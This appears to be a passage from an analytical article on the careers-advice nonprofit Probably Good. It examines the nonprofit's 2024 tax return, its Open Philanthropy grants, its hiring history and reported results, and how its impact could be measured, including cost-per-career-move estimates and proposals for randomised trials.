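The only public accounts belong to Probably Good Foundation Inc, a San Francisco nonprofit formed in 2024. Most US tax-exempt organisations of any size must file a Form 990, a yearly return of income, spending and senior pay. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, has the foundation's return for 2024:

| Item | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Income | $1,000,000 |
| Spending | $0 |
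| Staff costs | $0 |
| Reserves at year end | $1,000,000 |

Lucido's *Probably Good Foundation Inc* lists the same totals. The foundation's income was a single grant, which it held in cash, and it did not start operating until January 2025. Siviq's automatic ranking places its net margin at the top of its peer group only because the foundation had received a million dollars and not yet spent any.

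The return doesn't name the donor, but the money was probably the first half of Open Philanthropy's last published grant. Good Ventures lists that grant as $2,000,000 over two years, which is consistent with a first payment of half before the end of 2024. The foundation uses cash accounting, recording income only when it arrives, so a second payment due in 2025 would not appear in the 2024 return even if Open Philanthropy had already promised it.

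The other three grants must have gone mostly or entirely to another legal entity. Open Philanthropy awarded two of them before the foundation existed. The third, $250,000 in May 2024, isn't on the foundation's return, which lists only the $1,000,000 as income, though Open Philanthropy could have paid it after the year ended. Probably Good also had employees from the spring of 2022, but the foundation had none in 2024, so someone else was running the payroll.

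Probably Good may have had a fiscal sponsor, as new projects often do. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations and employs people on a project's behalf. Alternatively, the founders may have registered a company or charity in another country. Probably Good's announcements don't mention any such organization, and the funders' records list the recipient only as Probably Good. Good Ventures' tax returns might identify the legal recipient, since US private foundations have to list the recipients of their grants.

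The foundation's return lists four directors: the Nevo brothers, Anna Christina Thorsheim and Iddan Golomb. One of the four had left the board by the time of filing, and none was paid. The accounts had no independent audit, which matters little for a year with one transaction but would matter more in later years. According to Impala's *Probably Good Foundation Inc*, gifts to the foundation are tax-deductible for US donors, so it could raise money from individuals.

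The return for 2025 will be much more useful, because it should be the first to show what Probably Good spends on staff. It was normally due in May 2026, or in November with an extension. Until it is public, the $1,000,000 a year from Open Philanthropy is the closest available figure to a budget.

### Hiring beside the grants

Probably Good's job adverts are the best evidence of how it grew before 2025. The table sets them beside the award dates.

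| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Grant of $300,000 |
| April 2022 | First two employees announced |
| October 2022 | Five roles advertised |
| February 2023 | Grant of $455,800 for online content |
| April 2024 | Search for a chief executive |
| May 2024 | Grant of $250,000 for online content |
| September 2024 | Grant of $2,000,000 over two years |
| December 2024 | Three roles advertised |
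| July 2025 | Two roles advertised |

Probably Good's first employees were a researcher and a copywriter. In October 2022 it wrote that hiring them had effectively doubled the team, which implies a team of about four, including the founders. It then advertised for an operations lead, a head of growth, a career advisor, a community manager and a web developer.

Filling those five jobs looks ambitious given the funding on record. The first grant came to about $200,000 a year, and five full-time employees would have used all of it even at $40,000 each. Probably Good was willing to hire part-time for many of the roles and usually began with a paid trial of several months, so it may have committed to spending much less. It may also have expected the next grant, which came four months later, or had money from elsewhere.

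That next grant and the one after it were both for online content. A career advisor fits that purpose less easily than a web developer does. Probably Good nevertheless opened formal applications for advising in May 2023 and launched its job board a year later. It could have paid for these with what remained of the 2022 general support, or with money from another donor.

In April 2024 Probably Good advertised for a chief executive and wrote that its work had been "bottlenecked by management capacity", which suggests that money was not its main constraint. The claim is plausible, because the founders had built the organisation alongside other jobs. After what it called an extensive search, Probably Good chose Itamar, its head of growth, and Omer and Sella Nevo moved to the board.

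Probably Good itself connected hiring to a grant only in its December 2024 job adverts. In *Groups and/or Advising Lead*, it wrote that with a "substantial new grant from Open Philanthropy" and a new executive director it was ready to expand. The other two openings were for a generalist and a technical specialist. The dates can't show how the grant and the change of director affected each other. The search for a new director began five months before the award, but Open Philanthropy may have known about the planned change when it was deciding, and two years of funding may have made the job more attractive to a candidate.

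The adverts contain no pay figures, so they don't help much with estimating costs. In 2022 a reader asked for salary ranges, and in December 2024 another suggested including one. The advert offered only a "competitive salary" that depended on experience and location.

### Reported results

Until 2024, Probably Good's published results were mostly about readers. In its advert for a chief executive, it reported more than 100,000 page views in 2023 and said that monthly visits from unpaid sources had grown 449% year on year. It also estimated that about $1 of advertising could get a new user to read an entire article that they would otherwise not have read. That is cheap, but Probably Good didn't explain how it had worked out which readers would have come anyway. The figure is also a marginal cost, which would probably rise once the adverts had reached the easiest audience.

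In *We grew ~10x last year*, Probably Good (2026) published highlights of an internal assessment covering roughly the 18 months since the large grant. It counted more than 85 people whom it had helped move into impactful careers and more than 190 who had changed their career plans. It also counted more than 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating or learning a skill, taken by more than 380 people.

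Several of these figures came with a growth multiple, and dividing one by the other gives the approximate starting point.

| Measure | Figure in May 2026 | Stated growth | Implied starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into impactful careers | 85+ | 17 times | About 5 |
| Yearly clicks on job board roles | 150,000+ | 38 times | About 4,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29 times | About 450 |
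| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20 times | About 450 |

The multiples are large partly because the starting points were tiny. The rise to 85 career moves is a real improvement, but Probably Good could identify only about five in the previous evaluation period, whose length it didn't give. The job board opened only in May 2024, so its early click figures may cover only part of a year. The tenfold growth in the post's title doesn't match any single measure in the text.

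The figures also differ a lot in how closely they relate to doing good. A website can count clicks exactly, but a click may lead to nothing. Probably Good highlights the roles on its job board whose impact it is more confident in, and has explained that it deliberately lists other roles too. It expects many users to be better off with the wider choice, because a person may fit a less prominent role better or face less competition for it. But the total of 150,000 clicks includes both kinds of role.

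Probably Good's *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* announced the service's return in April 2025. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) reports that the service had roughly doubled its capacity by 18 November. By May 2026, Probably Good had hired two advisors and held more than 500 calls, or about nine a week if nearly all of them followed the relaunch. The advisors had also run 18 workshops for more than 380 people and sent employers over 240 referrals for 11 roles.

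Nobody has published a cost per career move, but a rough estimate is about $18,000. At $1,000,000 a year, Open Philanthropy's grant would provide $1.5 million over 18 months, divided among the 85 moves. The true cost could be lower if Probably Good spent less than it received, or higher if other donors contributed. The estimate also treats all the money as spent on career moves, and none on the newsletter, the guides or people who changed their plans but not yet their jobs.

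For comparison, $18,000 of advertising at $1 per read would buy 18,000 article reads. Advertising would be the cheaper route if more than one of those reads led to a career move, but it is hard to guess whether that would happen.

### The argument about measurement

The founders expected this difficulty from the beginning. A commenter on the launch post asked how the organisation would find out whether broad advice led more people into the highest-priority careers, and Probably Good replied with separate short-term and long-term plans.

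Careers take time to change, so in the short term the founders planned to measure proxies, such as changes in people's values, beliefs and plans. They expected noisy results and small samples, so they intended to rely heavily on qualitative evidence and on the judgement of people with experience in career advice.

Later they could use surveys like those by 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, which asked people how much a service had influenced them, as a benchmark for their own results. They also wanted to compare the careers chosen by people who had found 80,000 Hours through Probably Good with those chosen by people who had found it some other way. That comparison would take few resources, but the groups might have differed before they read anything. For example, someone who starts with Probably Good may already be less interested in longtermism.

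A reader suggested random assignment to get around this. Probably Good would pick applicants who suited both organisations, give half of them its usual advising and send the other half to 80,000 Hours, which might do the same in return. Each organisation would guarantee a call to everyone the other referred. Researchers could later compare which careers people had pursued, whether they had stayed in them, whether they liked the work and whether they seemed to be doing it well.

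Another commenter objected that most outcome measures vary a great deal between people and aren't very objective, and that the two organisations were hoping for different outcomes. The commenter added that people assigned to one adviser could still read the other's website, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

Calculations support the concern about sample size. Suppose 10% of people advised by one organisation make a good career move and 15% of those advised by the other do. A standard test would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If people read both websites and the gap shrank to 10% against 12.5%, the test would need about 2,500 in each group. Probably Good had held just over 500 calls by May 2026.

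The proposed trial would also have tested something narrower than what most donors care about. Both groups would have received advice, so equal results could have meant that both organisations were very helpful or that neither was. The sceptical commenter still offered to help set up a study, expecting Probably Good to have more applicants than it could advise. Allocating calls by lottery would create a comparison group of applicants who got no call, though some of them would find advice elsewhere.

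When Siobhan Ball, a reader, asked how Probably Good separated its own effect from changes that would have happened anyway, it answered in May 2026 that it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its help. It also looks at their written comments and at which services they used. It called this approach "very much a work in progress". The approach is closest to the founders' survey plan. Probably Good has not published a randomised trial of either kind, or the comparison of people who reached 80,000 Hours by different routes.

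The answers to such a question can change the result a lot. If the 85 people had, on average, a 60% chance of making the same move anyway, Probably Good would have caused the equivalent of 34 moves, and the crude cost above would rise from about $18,000 to about $44,000 per move. People are also bad at imagining what they would have done otherwise. Someone grateful for a call may give it too much credit, and someone who read a guide two years ago may have forgotten that it started them thinking. Probably Good hasn't said whether its figure of 85 already includes such an adjustment.

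In a comment under the same post, Aidan Alexander thanked Probably Good for its part in a hire at FarmKind, which raises money for charities that help farmed animals. FarmKind's first hire, whom he called excellent, had heard of the organization through Probably Good. Crediting Probably Good with the whole benefit would also require knowing what that person would otherwise have done and how good FarmKind's next-best candidate was.
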